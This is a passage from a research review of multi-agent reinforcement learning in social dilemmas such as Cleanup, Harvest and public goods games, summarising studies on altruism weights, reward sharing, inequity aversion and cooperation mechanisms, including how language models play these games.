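Here α is the weight on the agent's own reward, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum. Close to ρ = 0 it behaves like a product, and for very negative ρ it approaches the reward of the worse-off player. With equal weights, rewards of (3, 0) and (1.5, 1.5) both score 1.5 at ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.5, (3, 0) scores 0.75, while (1.5, 1.5) still scores 1.5.

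Wei and colleagues tested the formula with two agents in a version of Cleanup where half of all attempts to clean fail. They set α to 0.3 and ρ to 0.2, and trained each kind of agent ten times.

| Agents trained on | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Evenness of cleaning (1 = equal) | Total reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Average reward | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.18 |
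| Own reward with inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.74 | 0.31 |

In every run with own or average reward, one agent cleaned and the other did not. This is unsurprising for selfish agents, since cleaning alone is better than having no apples, as in the volunteer's dilemma. It is more surprising for agents that share a reward, because they could also have reached 0.31. These agents cleaned almost as much in total as the agents with the new formula, but got fewer apples for their effort. The formula therefore improved both the total and the division of labour.

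In Harvest, two agents trained with the formula earned a total reward of 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for agents trained on average reward and 0.49 for agents trained on their own reward, though each figure comes from a single training run. The two agents earned nearly equal rewards under every method, so the gain was in the total. Wei and colleagues also tested groups of five in Harvest and found no significant difference when they varied ρ between 1 and −1. Lowering ρ to −10 helped, but the total still fell during training.

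Too much altruism also did harm. In Cleanup, agents cleaned more when they gave more weight to their partner's reward, but when they gave almost no weight to their own, both the rewards and the cleaning became very uneven.

### How much reward seven agents must share

Researchers can also let agents exchange actual rewards. The self-interest level is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep, while splitting the rest equally among the others, and still prefer to cooperate. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) extended this measure to games played over time. The lowest possible level is 1/*n*, where all *n* agents receive the average reward.

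No formula gives the level in a game like Cleanup, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training. They began with one agent and added others one at a time, training each on its own reward. Once the group was complete, they gradually lowered the share of reward that agents kept, continuing to train them at each step. Their estimate is the largest share at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best total at any share. They started from selfish policies because agents that learn to cooperate from there at a given share would probably also do so from other starting points.

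They applied this to three games from Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for groups of agents, with five training runs for each.

| Game | Agents | Estimated self-interest level | Average total just above the level | Average total at the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 295 | 540 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 4,173 | 4,613 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | Not a social dilemma | – | – |

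An agent's own apple is worth about 2.5 times as much to it as another agent's apple at a share of 0.29, and twice as much at 0.25. In the linear public goods game the level equals *r*/*n*, so a seven-player version would match Commons Harvest at a multiplier *r* of roughly 2.1 to 2.3, and Clean Up at 1.75 to 2.

In Commons Harvest, two to four selfish agents kept the apples growing, but groups of five or more stripped the patches and the total harvest collapsed. An agent that takes one apple too many gets the whole apple but bears only a share of the later loss, and that share shrinks with each extra agent. Adding a third agent was not enough to cause the collapse in this game.

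In Clean Up, reward exchange led one agent to clean full-time. It picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the others earned. This can be a reasonable deal for the cleaner. If the other six agents each pick 100 apples, and everyone keeps a quarter of their own reward and splits the rest equally among the others, the cleaner receives 75 and each of the others 87.5. Without the exchange, the cleaner would receive nothing for the same work.

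In Externality Mushrooms, even a selfish agent gains in the long run by eating the mushrooms that benefit the group, so the game only looks like a dilemma. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 divided among all five agents, so the eater gets only 0.4. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones leads the others to eat more green ones later. Agents that trained on their own reward in the full group from the start ate almost only red mushrooms. Each would have gained by switching to green, so their training had not reached a Nash equilibrium. Agents that trained in gradually growing groups did learn to eat green ones.

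Willis and colleagues also tried every mix of two sets of learned policies, one that ate more green mushrooms and one that ate more red. Total reward was highest when one of the five agents followed the red-leaning policy. The game is therefore not a social dilemma by their definition, which requires each additional cooperator to raise the total.

### When equality gives the wrong incentive

Inequity aversion assumes that agents who behave equally well earn equal rewards. Demir and colleagues show what can go wrong when this assumption fails, using a prisoner's dilemma in which player 2 has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The rewards are years in prison, counted as losses.

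| | Player 2 stays silent | Player 2 confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stays silent | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| Player 1 confesses | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If both players stay silent, player 2 is 5 years worse off than player 1. By confessing alone, player 2 saves one year and cuts the gap to 2 years. With an envy weight of α, the gain from confessing rises from 1 to 1 + 3α, so disliking inequality makes defecting more tempting.

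Demir and colleagues propose rescaling each player's outcomes so that 0 is that player's worst and 1 is the best. Mutual silence gives both players 0.67, while a lone confessor gets 1 and the other player gets 0. When player 2 confesses alone, it is ahead on this scale and feels guilt instead of relief. The method also lets designers give stronger social motives to agents with more influence. Agents can learn how others are doing from the agents they can see, so none of them needs access to everyone's rewards.

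Demir and colleagues tested the corrected comparisons in Harvest with ten agents, five of which earned 1.5 per apple and five 0.5. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners were penalized so heavily for being behind that they learned to stop moving. With the target-ratio method of McKee and colleagues, low earners used the beam against high earners because that narrowed the gap. In this version of the game, the beam removes an agent from play for 25 steps. With the corrected comparisons, both groups harvested apples and both used the beam less. Demir and colleagues also report higher returns and more even treatment of the two groups. In a two-player version of Coins with unequal rewards, the corrected methods learned to cooperate faster.

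A fairer outcome in these games need not have a higher total. In the unequal version of Coins, a high earner who takes the low earner's coin gains 1.5 while the low earner loses 1, so the total rises by 0.5. The total also rises by 0.5 if the low earner takes it, so leaving the coin to its owner changes only who benefits. In Harvest, an apple is worth three times as much to a high earner, so if apples are scarce, the highest total requires low earners to leave them for the high earners. Fairness and the highest total conflict in the same way in the public goods game with unequal players.

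### Training on the product of rewards

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum of rewards with the sum of their logarithms. Maximising this is the same as maximising the product of the agents' rewards, one of the earlier alternatives to the highest total. The paper takes the logarithm of each agent's expected reward over the whole game, so agents don't have to earn equal amounts at every moment.

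The change gives more weight to agents that expect few apples. An extra apple for an agent that expects 4 counts five times as much as one for an agent that expects 20. The change also reduces the noise each agent receives from its teammates, because the rewards of successful teammates count for less.

Xu and colleagues trained seven agents in Cleanup with each objective. By the end of training, agents trained on the product collected about 120 apples per game, and all seven took similar amounts. Agents trained on the sum collected about 40. Only two of those seven learned to harvest, and the rest cleaned or did nothing. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount, was near 0.8 for the agents trained on the sum. Its maximum for seven agents is 6/7, or about 0.86, when one agent has everything.

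So the product improved both the total and how it was divided. The agents did better still when they gave somewhat more weight to their own reward. In a further comparison, groups collected the most apples when each agent gave the logarithm of every other agent's reward 0.7 times the weight of its own, and the fewest when each agent weighted everyone equally.

The test may have favoured the product, because games lasted only 100 steps and apples were so plentiful that the agents hardly had to compete for them. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that newer algorithms might help agents trained on the sum, and that they have not proved that their training method converges.

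### Charging agents for the harm they do

To take account of others, an agent needs to receive only the part of everyone's reward that its own actions affect. Zhang and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* with 640 simulated agents on a ring of 64 patches. Of the agents, 448 always produce a shared resource and 192 never do, so they learn only where to move. Each agent benefits from the resource on its patch and suffers from crowding.

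When all the agents moved at random, their total reward was about 2,199. When the producers learned from their own rewards, they gathered where the resource was richest, and the total fell to 1,759. The group got hardly any more benefit from the resource, but the reward lost to crowding rose from 352 to 858. The total was lower than with random movement in every condition where producers learned. The lowest total in the main comparisons was 1,599, when producers learned four times as fast as non-producers.

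Zhang and Zhao then penalized agents during training for the crowding they imposed on others, which recovered much of the loss. The penalty gives each agent a reason to consider the group without mixing the rewards of 639 others into its own. But the designer has to know in advance which harm to penalize.

### Language models in a public goods game

Language models can play such games without any training on them if researchers describe the rules in words and ask for a move. For *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues gave six models four social dilemmas and told each model to maximise its own points. One dilemma was a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5. At this multiplier, the combined points of any two players stay the same when one of them contributes.

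The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. When the games were played once, with no means of enforcing cooperation, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. In the public goods game, even GPT-4o withheld its contribution about 80% of the time. The models without reasoning defected too, although earlier studies had linked defection to models that reason before answering.

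The researchers then added four kinds of mechanism:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, which is more than grim trigger needs, and see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players meet new partners each round and see their partners' past moves. In one version, they also see how those partners' earlier partners had behaved.
- Mediation: players may hand their move to a mediator with a public rule, such as contributing only if everyone has delegated.
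- Contracts: players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, the models proposed the terms and voted on them. The table shows average payoffs over all four games, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows payoffs after models that earned more had gradually become more common in a simulated population.

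| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partners' own moves only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

All of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation in theory, but they differed greatly in practice. Contracts suited the public goods game especially well, since 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as withholding, whatever the other players did. Mediator proposals failed more often in that game than in the prisoner's dilemma. With reputation, models other than the two Gemini versions withheld or undercut their partners in 50–100% of first moves in the public goods game and one other game, before players had any record to judge.

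The averages combine the public goods game with three two-player games, so they don't show whether three players found cooperation harder than two. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model increased cooperation. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, which is above the score for full cooperation, because payments between players can raise one player's score while lowering another's.

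### Policies that exist but training misses

The clearest case of agents failing to learn a good joint policy involves no conflict of interest. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, put two agents in a small grid with two locked doors and one key. An agent gets 0.5 for opening its own door, and each gets a further 1 if both doors are opened. The best plan is to use the key and then drop it for the other agent. Dropping it after use doesn't reduce an agent's own reward.

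Malenfant and Richards first tried nine learning algorithms, including several designed for teams. After training, the agents using each algorithm opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. An agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other agent has used it and left it there, so it has trouble learning that dropping keys leads to the larger reward. Telling agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help. When agents could also see their own last action, those with a simple learning method did much better than chance, but those with more elaborate algorithms still failed.

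By the earlier argument, all the games in this section have a joint maximum, even when the players see different things. A low total after training on the sum therefore suggests that the training failed to find it. In the Cleanup experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues, agents with another objective reached a higher total in the same game, which would have been impossible if the agents trained on the sum had found the joint maximum. In Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues found that seven agents with a fully shared reward together collected fewer apples than a single agent did alone. The seven would have done better if one had harvested while the other six waited in an empty corner.

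The self-interest levels therefore indicate how much reward agents needed to share to reach the best total that training could find, which in Commons Harvest was below the best possible total.

Only a few of the findings concern which joint policy is best. In Externality Mushrooms and the unequal version of Coins, the behaviour researchers label cooperative doesn't always raise the total reward. The experiments don't show whether these larger games have a joint policy that is best for every subgroup, or one in which each player's part is best for all the others, because nobody trained or scored agents by those standards.
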